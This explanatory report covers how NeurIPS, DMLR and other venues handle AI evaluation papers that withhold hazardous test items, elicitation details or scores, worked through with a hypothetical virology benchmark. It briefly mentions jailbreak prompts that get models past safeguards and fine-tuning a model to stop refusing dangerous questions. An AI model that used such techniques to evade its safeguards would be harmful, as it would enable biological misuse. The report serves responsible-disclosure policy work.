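# Peer review and venue policies for AI papers with withheld hazardous evaluation data

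## What do these papers withhold, and why does it matter for peer review?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the idea, argued that developers need such tests to make responsible decisions about training and releasing models. Many leading AI companies have since committed to running these tests regularly. They publish the results in model reports, which accompany new models, but often give little detail about how they ran the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard to fix this for chemical and biological tests.

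Researchers submit other evaluations to conferences and journals as papers. They ask outside experts to judge a result but may not want to circulate some of the evidence for it.

### The parts of an evaluation that may be hazardous

A common form of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items. Each item is a question or task with its answer key or scoring rule. Conferences call the data, code and other material behind a paper's results its artifacts. The test items are usually the main artifact of a benchmark paper.

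The questions in a biology benchmark may name a pathogen and a technique, and the answer key contains an expert's correct solution. Readers need both to judge the benchmark. Errors in the key distort every score that depends on it, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that example questions show how hard the test is and how closely it resembles the real threat. Under their standard, evaluators should provide at least one example item with a sample answer, but may redact major parts if readers can still see how complex the task is.

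Model outputs can be as sensitive as the answer key, because a good answer to a dangerous question can cause harm if published. For this reason, *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of how much hazardous biomedical detail models reveal under pressure, calls for restricted access to prompts and responses that contain unnecessary operational detail. Its unrestricted release includes the grading rubric, the analysis code, the aggregate results, descriptions of 24 scenarios, and some model responses with placeholders for the operational details. Reviewers can use these responses to see how the rubric is meant to work, but can only partly check whether a particular response earned its grade.

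Elicitation details are the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and other methods that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, treats a capability claim without these details as a claim about only one testing configuration. It cites the evaluation group Apollo Research's observation that models that fail a task without tools often succeed with better elicitation. So a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try very hard. But the same methods could help someone draw out dangerous capabilities in order to use them, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities among the information that could be sensitive to share.

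Experts disagree about where to draw this line. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorted the parts of a biological evaluation into three levels of disclosure in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The Forum put elicitation details in the middle level, for trusted networks only, but noted that many experts wanted them public. As a compromise, it suggested that evaluators publish the hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools, and withhold the rest.

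Sometimes the scores are sensitive too. MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks, tested how well eight AI systems withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around a model's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives each system's overall result and the results for each hazard category pooled across systems, but not each system's score in each category. This is partly because those scores are sensitive and partly because MLCommons decided to release them only with margins of error, which the current version cannot adequately supply. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises against drawing attention to especially vulnerable models, and says that researchers whose model has crossed a danger threshold may choose to publish little beyond an overall risk level. It also reports that some experts want more openness than usual when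 researchers find that a model lacks a capability, since others may rely on that claim when they judge the model safe.

### Information hazards

Writers on this subject usually call the underlying danger an information hazard, a term that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. The definition covers only true information, so it may include a model's correct answer to a virology question but not a wrong one.

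Bostrom also distinguished several kinds of information hazard, three of which fit evaluation papers well. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which may be enough for a capable person to work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent possibility, even one already in the open literature, because an adversary with many options gains from knowing which to pursue. An answer key is mostly a data hazard. A headline score contains no procedure, but a reader could use it to choose which model to ask, so if it is a hazard at all, it is an attention hazard.

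Nearly all knowledge could help somebody do harm, so biosecurity researchers have looked for a narrower category. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, keeps Bostrom's definition and adds the "information hazard of concern", which it defines as information that a person could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The working paper treats this as equivalent to "dual-use research of concern" in a US government policy of May 2024, which the government has since rescinded, according to the National Academies' workshop proceedings *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). The broader term "dual-use research" covers any research whose results can serve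 both beneficial and harmful ends.

Calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it. Bostrom explicitly set aside how common and serious such hazards are and how they compare with the benefits of information. Under the RAND framework, researchers rate probability and impact on five-point scales. The outcome can be full publication, publication without certain methods or data, or, in rare cases, a halt to the project.

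### Three reasons for withholding

Authors who hold back test material may have any of three reasons, and they often give more than one at once.

The most obvious reason to withhold hazardous evaluation data is that somebody could use the questions, answers or methods to do harm.

Contamination is a worry about measurement. If test items are on the open web, developers may train on them, knowingly or not, and a later model can then score well by recall. Maple and colleagues observe that the more of a benchmark is public, the harder it is to establish that a model did not train on it. This applies to school arithmetic benchmarks as much as to those about pathogens. A common remedy is to release part of the benchmark and keep a comparable set of test items unpublished, as a private hold-out set.

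Commercial secrecy covers material that is valuable to its owner, such as questions a company paid experts to write or a fine-tuning method it does not want competitors to copy. At the National Academies workshop, Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, said that authors ask for exceptions to data and code sharing mainly on grounds of intellectual property, privacy and biosecurity, and that editors often do not accept intellectual property as a sufficient reason. They handle biosecurity cases one by one.

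The guidance documents tend to give these reasons together without distinguishing them. McCaslin and colleagues, in a single sentence, exempt developers from publishing what could endanger national security or reveal proprietary methods. The Frontier Model Forum cites misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards as grounds for keeping training data private. MLCommons keeps its attack set undisclosed to prevent both misuse and overfitting, the tuning of a system to the particular test. Even the term "information hazard" doesn't always refer to a security risk, since Bostrom's typology includes an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival firm obtains one's trade secrets.

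The reasons for withholding data justify different amounts of secrecy. Contamination is a good reason not to post test items where developers collect training data, but a weak reason not to show them to a few reviewers who have promised confidentiality. A signed agreement might resolve a commercial concern. Misuse is harder to address, because authors may not want an unvetted stranger to have the material at all, whatever that stranger has promised. Some reasons also last longer than others. Authors can release contamination-sensitive items once they retire the benchmark, but a working laboratory protocol may stay dangerous for decades.

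### Withholding from the public and withholding from reviewers

Public access and reviewer access to the material are separate decisions. For example, under the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines for reviewers of evaluation and dataset papers, reviewers should have a new dataset at submission even in the rare cases where access is restricted. Gated access, which NeurIPS calls credentialized access, falls between full release and full secrecy. Only people who register or obtain approval can see the material. Tiered access is a form of gated access with stricter approval for more hazardous material.

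Organisations unconnected to a journal or conference also check withheld material. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several AI developers already share many details of their evaluations with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers who omit hazardous details from a public report show them to an independent party, which then adds a statement to the report. Maple and colleagues say that MLCommons reserves its full evidence for authorised auditors and researchers, and that a member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations. A government institute may therefore have studied test items that no peer reviewer has seen. A data statement that reads "available to qualified researchers" doesn't specify whether the paper's own reviewers had access.

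### How a paper passes through review

Conferences review very large numbers of papers on a fixed schedule. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The NeurIPS main track handbook (2026) describes the usual steps. Authors upload an anonymous paper by the deadline and may add code and data in a separate file. Review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. The organisers can reject a paper without full review (desk rejection), for example if it reveals its authors' names. Reviewers score and comment on the other papers. An area chair oversees each paper's reviewers, leads their discussion and recommends a decision, which more senior chairs then go over. If a reviewer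 or area chair flags an ethical problem, the paper may also go to ethics review, a second review limited to ethical concerns.

In 2026 the main reviewing period ran from May 29 to June 25. Authors saw the reviews on July 22, had until July 27 for a first response, and received decisions on September 24. They could not submit a revised paper or upload files with their responses, but they could send the area chair an anonymous link to code if reviewers asked for it. After acceptance, authors prepare the camera-ready version, the final text for publication.

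Several of these rules affect how hazardous material can be reviewed. NeurIPS tells reviewers to keep submitted code and data confidential and not to share them with unapproved language models, which partly addresses the worry about contamination. Double-blind review makes misuse harder to guard against, because authors cannot vet reviewers whose names they do not know. The short response period leaves little time to arrange special access that authors did not plan before the deadline. NeurIPS also publishes the reviews and discussion of accepted papers, so a dangerous test item quoted in a reviewer's comment could become public.

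At journals, by contrast, an editor screens each manuscript and decides whether to send it to reviewers. The reviewers only make recommendations, and the editor or editorial board makes the decision, as Editage's *Peer review process and editorial decision making at journals* explains. Many machine learning journals accept papers on a rolling schedule instead of once a year. In *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*, Springer Nature describes its process as confidential between editors, authors and reviewers, and says it will not confirm whether it has received a given paper. An editor who knows who the authors and reviewers are, and has no conference date to meet, can more easily negotiate access to sensitive material or consult a biosecurity expert. Vinson told the National Academies workshop that editors do usually consult several experts in borderline cases, but that journals have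 no good general solution.

### An invented benchmark

In a hypothetical paper, researchers write a benchmark of 300 virology questions, each with one correct answer in the key, and mark every response right or wrong. An AI model answers each question once and gets 165 right (55%). The researchers also recruit virology specialists and pool their work so that each question has exactly one specialist answer. The specialists get 105 right (35%). The model leads by 20 percentage points, or 60 questions, and the paper's main claim is that it outperforms specialists on this kind of problem.

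The team is withholding the questions only because it thinks they are hazardous and could be misused. It has no product to protect and would let others train on the questions if they were harmless. Without printing any of them, it can still report most of what McCaslin and colleagues ask for, including the number and format of the questions, the qualifications of the people who wrote and checked the answer key, how it recruited the specialists, and the conditions under which the model and the specialists answered. It has not yet decided whether the reviewers may see the questions.

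## May a dataset or benchmark paper keep its test items private?

The virology team could send its paper to the Evaluations and Datasets track at NeurIPS, which publishes new datasets, benchmarks and studies of evaluation alongside the main conference papers. NeurIPS called it the Datasets and Benchmarks track until 2026. The track received 1,995 submissions in 2025, about twice as many as in 2023, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

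Under the 2026 rules, authors may keep some test items private if the paper's main contribution is a dataset that they release. In exceptional cases they may restrict access to a whole dataset, provided that a large section of the public can still get access. NeurIPS may reject a paper without full review if reviewers cannot open the dataset it introduces.

These rules apply only to papers that introduce a new dataset. The renamed track also invites papers that study evaluation itself, such as critiques of existing benchmarks, and many of those need no new data. But NeurIPS tells reviewers to apply the dataset requirements to any paper with a new dataset, whatever contribution type its authors select, so the virology team could not avoid the rules by labelling its paper a study of evaluation methods.

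### From submission to publication

Full papers were due on May 6, 2026. According to the track's FAQ (NeurIPS, 2026), data and code do not count as supplementary material, so authors had to submit them in final form by the same day.

Where authors host a dataset affects whether it can stay private during review. NeurIPS's hosting guidelines recommend Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML, and NeurIPS later reported that more than 80% of the papers accepted in 2025 used them. Dataverse and Kaggle let authors share an unpublished dataset through a private link, but authors who use Hugging Face or OpenML must make the dataset public when they submit. Authors may use another site if reviewers can reach the data through a link and the data will stay available for the long term.

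Authors then describe the dataset in a Croissant file, a standard format that software can read. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) explained in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that machine learning tools can load a dataset directly from such a file, and that NeurIPS can check the description automatically. The core of the file records the dataset's licence, its structure and a direct address for each data file. The four recommended platforms generate this part. For the virology benchmark, it would list a column of questions and a column of answers, with an address where a program could download both. The Croissant file need not contain any questions, but once the dataset is public, that address could help a developer's software collect them as training data.

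Since 2026, authors have also had to add "responsible AI" metadata to the file, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. The fields include the dataset's limitations, biases and collection methods. In the social impact field, authors describe the dataset's possible effects, including risks of misuse and any steps taken to reduce them. NeurIPS may reject a paper that omits these fields. The virology team would therefore have to acknowledge the misuse risk in writing, but doing so would not excuse it from sharing the questions.

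The access rule is the most important one for hazardous material. In its 2026 call for papers, NeurIPS requires that all reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs can get the data and code at submission, without a personal request to the lead researcher. A personal request would reveal to the authors who was reviewing their paper, and a slow or selective reply could keep some reviewers out. Authors also cannot substitute a sample for the full dataset. If a dataset is larger than 4 gigabytes, NeurIPS asks for a sample in addition to the full dataset.

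Before submitting, authors can run their Croissant file through an online validator, which tests whether the file is complete and whether software can load the data. After the deadline, NeurIPS runs its own checks and may desk-reject a paper if the file is invalid or the data are inaccessible. Reviewers of the remaining papers receive an automated report on whether the links work, the hosting platform is acceptable and the required metadata are present. The report covers only technical compliance, so a benchmark with a wrong answer key could pass every check. NeurIPS therefore tells reviewers to use their own judgement. It also reminds them that they may still be able to open a dataset that its software could not, which can easily happen with gated data.

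Some reviewers do not inspect a dataset even when they have access to it. After NeurIPS sent authors its decisions in 2025, 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers (under 6%) answered a survey. NeurIPS found that 77% of them had accessed the datasets easily, around 10% had run into difficulties such as broken links, and 11% had judged the submission from the paper alone, without inspecting the data directly. Those who responded may have been more diligent than the rest, so the true share who never opened the data could be higher.

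If NeurIPS accepts the paper, the authors must make the data and code public by the camera-ready deadline. NeurIPS may remove the paper from the conference and its proceedings if they don't, or if they change the dataset in a way that invalidates the reviews. Authors who show reviewers 300 questions and then publish only the 200 least dangerous therefore risk having their paper removed.

### Private links, hold-out sets and missing code

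NeurIPS allows several partial exceptions. The simplest is a private preview link from Dataverse or Kaggle, which opens an unpublished dataset for anyone who has the link. Authors can use it to keep their questions off the open web from the May deadline until after the September decisions. Reviewers are also less likely to expose the questions to a model by accident during that time, because NeurIPS bans reviewers on this track from using any language model in their work. Authors must make the dataset public only if NeurIPS accepts the paper, and in that case the preview link has only postponed the risk of misuse.

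NeurIPS lets authors keep a private hold-out set unpublished permanently. They must describe it in the paper, and the public portion of the dataset must be the paper's main contribution and meet the hosting requirements. The public portion may include its own test set, collected in the same way as the private one. NeurIPS gives contamination as an example of a reason for a hold-out set in its FAQ, so other reasons may also be acceptable.

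NeurIPS does not set a minimum size for the public portion or say whether reviewers must see the private portion. The more natural reading is that authors may withhold the private portion from reviewers as well as from the public, because the FAQ applies the hosting requirements only to the public portion. However, the general access rule could be read as covering both.

NeurIPS requires authors to release code at submission if their main contribution is something that other people will run, such as a benchmark suite or a software tool, and reviewers need to inspect how it works. If the contribution is an analysis, a method or an empirical finding, NeurIPS encourages authors to release code but does not require it, provided that the paper has enough detail for a meaningful review. Authors who leave out the code must explain why in the submission form. Reviewers then decide whether they can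 assess the claims without it, and the paper may be rejected if they can't.

NeurIPS's guidance on benchmark code is inconsistent. Its call for papers lists benchmark suites among the contributions that require code. But in its reviewer guidelines, NeurIPS only "strongly encourages" code for papers about benchmark design, and asks reviewers to consider the authors' justification if the code is missing. An author who wants to withhold a benchmark's code can't tell in advance which standard a reviewer will apply.

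This exception could help authors who want to withhold elicitation details. A team whose main contribution is a finding about a model could leave out code that contains those details and describe its approach in general terms. Reviewers would then have to decide whether the description was enough, and they might need the same details that the team considered dangerous. The exception does not cover data, so reviewers would still need access to any new test items the team had written.

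### The conditions for gated access

Authors may restrict access to a dataset if NeurIPS agrees that this is necessary for the public good, for example because the data contain sensitive medical information. The access procedure must already be established, and it must meet three conditions:

- It is open to a large section of the public.
- It gives people a quick response and quick access to the data.
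- Somebody guarantees to maintain it for many years.

NeurIPS gives the example of PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data. Anyone can get access once they have learned how to handle data about human subjects and agreed to the rules.

NeurIPS calls gated access an exceptional measure. Authors may not use it to limit access for other reasons, for example by requiring a data transfer agreement (a contract setting the terms on which one organisation supplies data to another). When authors declare that their dataset is gated, NeurIPS checks whether the gate is necessary, open and efficient, and it may desk-reject a paper that misuses the exception. Reviewers can also tell their area chair if they cannot access the data or think the gate breaks the rules.

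NeurIPS requires every accepted dataset to be public by the camera-ready deadline, but does not explain how this applies to a dataset that is permanently gated. Presumably a dataset behind an approved gate counts as public, since the exception would otherwise end at that deadline, when authors most need it.

None of the call for papers, the FAQ, the hosting guidelines or the reviewer guidelines lists hazardous content as a reason for withholding data. The nearest provisions are the metadata field on misuse and the phrase "ethical or public-interest reasons", which NeurIPS uses to tell reviewers why a dataset might be gated. One of its examples for ethics review also concerns a child-safety dataset that lacks an appropriate gate. Researchers submitting a virology benchmark could reasonably argue that preventing misuse serves the public good, because the FAQ mentions medical data only as an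 example. But that would be their own reading of the rule, and they would learn whether NeurIPS agreed only after submitting.

### Gated access and anonymous reviewers

People usually have to identify themselves to get access to a gated dataset. If the authors manage access, they will see the name of everyone who applies while the paper is under review, and they can guess that some applicants are reviewers.

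NeurIPS suggests two ways around this in its FAQ. Authors can send reviewers a private preview link that works without credentials, or they can create an account with permission to view the dataset and share the login details in a private message on OpenReview, the site that hosts the review process. Reviewers who lack instructions can ask for them there, but should not discuss anything else of substance with the authors at that stage. NeurIPS also warns reviewers that links in a paper may record their IP addresses, which can sometimes reveal where a person works.

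Both solutions protect reviewers' anonymity by letting them skip the access procedure. With a shared account, the authors can see that somebody opened the files, but they cannot tell which reviewer it was or hold that person to a signed agreement. If a question later leaked, they would be unlikely to trace it. This may be acceptable for medical data, which reviewers have little reason to misuse. It is more serious for hazardous material, because the authors would be giving it to several people whom nobody had vetted for that purpose. NeurIPS knows who the reviewers are and binds them to confidentiality, so the authors would have to rely on NeurIPS to deal with a breach.

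A gate can also reveal the authors' identities to the reviewers, for example if a university hosts the data on its own platform. In that case, NeurIPS permits single-blind review, in which only the reviewers are anonymous, if the paper mainly contributes a dataset and there is a good reason. NeurIPS tells reviewers that papers about benchmark design must always be double-blind, so a team with a gated benchmark on a university server would probably do better to submit it as a dataset.

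### The virology benchmark under four choices

The virology team would satisfy every rule on data by releasing all 300 questions with the answer key. It could share them through a preview link during review and publish the questions only after acceptance. Reviewers could check the key and confirm that the model got 165 questions right and the specialists got 105. But publication would expose the questions to misuse, and the team could not take them back once other people downloaded them.

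Gated access looks like a better fit, though much depends on who is granted access. The team might ask users to give their names, take a short course on biosecurity and promise not to share the questions. This closely resembles the PhysioNet procedure, so it would probably be open enough for NeurIPS. It would keep the questions away from software that collects training data and leave a record of who had downloaded them. It would do less to stop someone who intended harm, since that person could also take the course and make the promise. Training works well for medical data because the main danger there is careless handling by well-meaning researchers.

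Stricter access rules might admit only people at institutions with a biosafety committee, after a staff member had reviewed each person's reasons. These rules would be more likely to prevent misuse, but they would exclude most of the public, including many AI researchers who might want to run the benchmark, and reviewing each request could take too long to count as rapid access. Some of the paper's reviewers might not qualify. If the team gave them a shared login instead, it would be waiving its security rules for people it could not identify.

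A gate strict enough to stop a determined person would probably fail NeurIPS's openness condition. NeurIPS's example is a gate that anyone can pass by learning and accepting the rules, which is hard to reconcile with one that turns people away because of where they work. The team could still argue that several thousand qualified scientists are a large section of the public, since NeurIPS gives no minimum number. The team's best chance may be a gate that verifies everyone's identity but requires no affiliation. People who have proved who they are have more to lose if they misuse the questions, although some would not be deterred. The team would also need to find an organisation that already runs such a gate, because NeurIPS asks for an established procedure and a guarantee of long-term maintenance.

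A third choice is to release 100 questions and keep the other 200 as a private hold-out set. This works well for detecting contamination. If the team divides the questions at random, the two sets will be similar, and a model that has memorised the public questions should do noticeably worse on the private ones. However, a random split protects poorly against misuse because it would put 100 hazardous questions on the web. The team could instead release the 100 safest questions, but these might differ from the others in difficulty or subject.

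Suppose the model and the specialists each answered 45 of the 100 public questions correctly. The model would then have answered 120 of the 200 private questions correctly and the specialists 60, so the model's entire lead would come from questions that nobody outside the team could inspect. NeurIPS requires the public portion to be the main contribution, so the team would have to present the paper mainly as a dataset of 100 safer virology questions, with the comparison on the private questions as a secondary result.

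If the team withheld everything, it would break the access rule and could expect a desk rejection. It could instead write a paper about how to write and check hazardous test questions, and demonstrate the method on harmless ones. In its 2025 call for papers, NeurIPS welcomed papers about data collection practices "even if the data itself cannot be shared", but said that authors could not list private datasets as contributions and should also validate their methods on public data or tools. The 2026 call still invites papers on data collection practices but no longer includes either statement, so it is less clear how reviewers would treat such a paper now. Either way, the finding that the model outperforms specialists could not be the paper's main contribution.

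The team might well prefer to let reviewers check the result against all 300 questions and never publish them, but the track has no exception for this. A preview link would satisfy the access rule during review, but the team would then have to publish the questions or lose its place in the proceedings.

### How the rules have changed

In 2021, the track's first year, NeurIPS already required datasets to be available without a personal request. It also set the same conditions for gated access, in almost the same words and with the same PhysioNet example. Shevlane and colleagues argued two years later that developers need dangerous capability evaluations. This timing may help explain why the conditions fit medical privacy better than misuse.

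The early rules were more flexible about timing. Authors could keep a dataset private as long as reviewers had access. In select cases, with a strong justification, they could delay its release for up to a year after the submission deadline. NeurIPS kept this option from 2022 through 2024. A year's delay could have given AI developers time to improve their safeguards before a dangerous question became public, though it would not have made the question safe.

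In 2025, NeurIPS dropped the option of delaying release for a year and required authors to publish their data by the camera-ready deadline. It also made Croissant files mandatory, which it had only encouraged the year before. Aroyo and colleagues wanted to make datasets easier to find, load and check. They wrote that reviewers had lacked a reliable, standard way to assess datasets, and that the tools for producing Croissant files had become much easier to use. They did not discuss hazardous data. The 2025 NeurIPS FAQ contained the rule on private hold-out sets in nearly its present form.

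The 2026 rules made double-blind review the default, made the code rule depend on the type of contribution, and made the responsible AI fields mandatory. Those fields were optional in 2025, and few authors filled them in. Since 2021, NeurIPS has asked authors to explain more about the risks of their datasets and has given them less freedom to delay publication.

### The policy at DMLR

The virology team could also consider DMLR, a journal for research on machine learning data. DMLR instructs authors who submit new datasets to follow the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks guidelines by supplying materials including documentation, a licence, a plan for hosting and maintenance, and a link where reviewers can view and download the data. This list resembles the older NeurIPS rules and doesn't include Croissant. It isn't clear whether authors must also follow the changes NeurIPS has made since 2025.

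Reviewers at DMLR would still expect to see the test items. In its *Reviewer Guidelines*, the journal asks them to consider whether a dataset paper includes a link for reviewers and whether a benchmark paper has enough detail for others to reproduce the results. It has no written exception for private hold-out sets and no written conditions for gated access.

DMLR may be more flexible about public access. Authors can choose any host as long as they ensure access to the data, "possibly through a curated interface", and the guidelines set no date by which the dataset must be public. The team could read this as permission for a website that runs a model on the questions and returns a score without displaying the questions. The journal does not say whether it would accept that arrangement, but the team would have more time to ask. Decisions usually take four to six months and can take up to ten,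 and the action editor can extend the review and discussion periods. Review is single-blind, so the team would not need an anonymous account to hide its identity, but it would still have to give the questions to anonymous reviewers.

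## What must authors share in the main conference tracks?

Unlike the Evaluations and Datasets track, the NeurIPS main track apparently lets authors show test items to reviewers without ever publishing them. Authors can upload code and data in a ZIP file of up to 100 megabytes, which is ample for the virology team's 300 questions. After acceptance, NeurIPS "strongly" encourages them to share code and data but does not require it. This is an interpretation of the 2026 handbook, which also says that authors "should" provide public links once a paper is accepted.

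The other general venues have their own rules. ICML and ICLR are the other two large machine learning conferences. ACL Rolling Review is a shared reviewing service for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and authors choose a conference to consider their paper after they get their reviews. TMLR (Transactions on Machine Learning Research) is a journal that reviews papers as they arrive.

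| Venue | Required | Encouraged | What authors must explain if they withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS main track, 2026 | A completed checklist and a reasonable way to reproduce the results | Code and new datasets | A short reason for each "no" on the checklist |
| ICML 2026 | Anything critical to judging the paper, in its main body | Code | Nothing specific, but missing code can count against the paper |
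| ICLR 2027 | No code or data | Code and a reproducibility statement | Nothing specific |
| ACL Rolling Review, late 2026 | A completed checklist, and key material in the main paper | Software and data | A reason for each "no" on the checklist |
| TMLR 2026 | Accurate, convincing and clear evidence for the claims | No separate item in the reviewer guidelines | Whatever reviewers need in order to find the evidence convincing |

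None of the four conferences requires every author to submit code or data. ICML comes closest to penalising those who don't, because it considers "easy availability of code" in its decisions, but it does not say how much weight this carries. TMLR reviewers answer two yes-or-no questions: whether convincing evidence supports the claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. They also list the changes they want and mark the critical ones. A reviewer could therefore make acceptance depend on seeing a few sample questions, and the authors would have time to negotiate.

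### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS (2021) developed its paper checklist with input from dozens of researchers and drew on earlier reproducibility checklists and schemes for documenting datasets and models. The version in the 2026 author template has 16 questions, which authors answer with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and one or two sentences of justification. NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that lack the checklist and publishes the final answers with accepted papers. The virology team's reason for withholding its questions would therefore have to be safe to publish. "The questions could help someone misuse a pathogen" reveals little, but a sentence naming the most dangerous technique in the set could be an attention hazard.

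NeurIPS reminds reviewers in its handbook that answering "no" to some questions "is typically not grounds for rejection". The template's example of a good reason to answer "no" is that error bars would have taken too much computation. But NeurIPS warns authors that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably on question 1, which asks whether the abstract and introduction describe the paper's claims accurately, and on question 4, which covers reproducibility. The handbook's scoring scale also lists inadequate reproducibility among the typical faults of a paper that deserves a "reject".

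Questions 4 and 5 are easy to confuse. Question 5 is whether the authors provide open access to their data and code, and NeurIPS accepts "no" as an answer. Reviewers cannot reject a paper just for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, "e.g., for a new open-source benchmark". The virology team could point out that its benchmark is not open-source. A reviewer could reply that open-source benchmarks are only an example, and that the test questions are central to a benchmark paper. The team would have a better case if it presented the paper as a finding about how a model compares with specialists.

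Question 4 asks whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce the main results, as far as this affects the main claims. It applies even if the authors share no code or data. NeurIPS accepts many ways of making results reproducible, including detailed instructions or access to a hosted model. When a model is closed, authors may, for example, limit access to registered users, but other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". The virology team could offer to run other people's models on its questions and send back the scores. Others could then repeat the test, though they still could not check the answer key. If the team offers nothing like this, the accurate answer to question 4 is probably "no".

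Question 11 asks whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS suggests usage guidelines, restricted access and safety filters for models, acknowledges that providing effective safeguards is difficult, and asks authors to make a good-faith effort. The question is awkward to answer when authors release nothing, because they have no release to safeguard. But "N/A" means that the paper poses no such risks, which the virology team does not believe. The team's best answer is probably "yes", with a sentence explaining that it has withheld the questions and how it controls access to them.

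If the team releases no new assets, it can also answer "N/A" to Question 13, which asks for documentation of them. Question 14 still applies because it asks for the full instructions given to human participants. The team could print what it told the specialists about time limits and permitted resources without printing the evaluation questions.

ACL Rolling Review based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one. It also accepts a "no" with a proper justification, but it desk-rejects papers whose authors systematically leave out justifications or references to the relevant sections. It asks how many examples the data contain, how the authors ran their experiments and what risks the work poses, but unlike NeurIPS, it does not ask whether they have released their data and code. Under the policy in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*,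 the answers also become public if a conference accepts the paper.

### How much detail about elicitation is enough?

Neither checklist mentions prompts or elicitation, so reviewers have to apply general questions about experimental setup that were written for ordinary model training. NeurIPS asks for enough detail in the main text for readers to understand the results, and lets authors put the rest in an appendix or with the code. How this applies to each kind of elicitation detail is open to interpretation.

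Authors should always report the number of attempts, because readers need it to interpret a result and it helps nobody do harm. ACL Rolling Review asks authors to make clear whether a result is a maximum, an average or a single run, and the difference can be very large. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, ten independent tries give it an 89% chance of at least one correct answer (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). A reader who didn't know about the other nine tries would badly misjudge the model.

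Reviewers would also expect to know which tools the model had, such as web search, a programming environment or specialist biology software. ACL Rolling Review asks for the version and settings of existing software packages. If the authors built a tool they consider dangerous, they can usually explain what it does and keep the code private.

A reviewer would normally expect the exact wording of a prompt, or at least a template. An ordinary instruction such as "answer the question and explain your reasoning" is safe to print, but a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards may not be. Authors could summarise that prompt and report the model's score with and without it. The reviewer would then know how much the prompt affected the score, but would have to trust that the summary was accurate.

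Fine-tuning data may be the most difficult to withhold under the NeurIPS rules. If a paper's contribution is a new model, NeurIPS expects authors to provide access to it or a way to rebuild it, such as instructions for constructing the training data. Suppose the virology team had fine-tuned a model to stop refusing dangerous questions. Both the model and the instructions could be hazardous. The team could still report the size, source and general subject of the training data, the training settings, and how it checked that the data contained none of the 300 test questions. That check matters most for the score, because a good score would mean very little if the model had trained on the answers. However, a reviewer cannot confirm from a summary that the test questions were excluded.

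The amount of effort matters too, especially if the authors conclude that a model is not dangerous. NeurIPS asks how much computation each experiment took and whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more than the paper reports. Authors can answer this without revealing any method. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggested publishing the hours spent on elicitation. ACL Rolling Review tells its reviewers not to hold missing experiments against a paper unless its claims depend on them. Authors don't need further elicitation to support a claim that a model scored 55% under stated conditions, but if they claim it cannot score higher, a reviewer could fairly ask what else they tried.

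Authors cannot always solve these problems by moving the details elsewhere. ICML and ACL Rolling Review both ask authors to put anything critical to the assessment in the main paper. ACL Rolling Review also tells authors not to refer "for further detail" to documents that reviewers cannot see, and says it will desk-reject papers that break this rule. The rule's wording would cover a sentence such as "the full prompts are in a restricted report", although it appears among the instructions on anonymity and may be mainly meant to stop authors from citing their own unpublished work.

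### Who sees the material during review?

Reviewers at all these conferences must keep submissions confidential. NeurIPS forbids them to share or discuss a submission, or to use its ideas, code or results in their own work before these are public. ICML forbids them to share papers or use the material for anything except the review. ACL Rolling Review also forbids them to give confidential information to outside services that may keep it, including some popular AI services.

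These rules mainly protect authors from leaks and stolen ideas, so they do less to prevent misuse than to prevent contamination. The NeurIPS confidentiality rules do not cover how reviewers should store files securely or when they should delete them.

Conferences choose reviewers for their knowledge of machine learning and don't check whether they should handle dangerous biology. ICML asks for two published papers and the research experience of a second-year graduate student. At NeurIPS and ICLR, reviewers also have some influence over which papers they receive, because they bid on submissions. In a warning about collusion between authors and reviewers, NeurIPS says that a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively in past years. Someone who wanted the virology questions could bid on the paper to get them.

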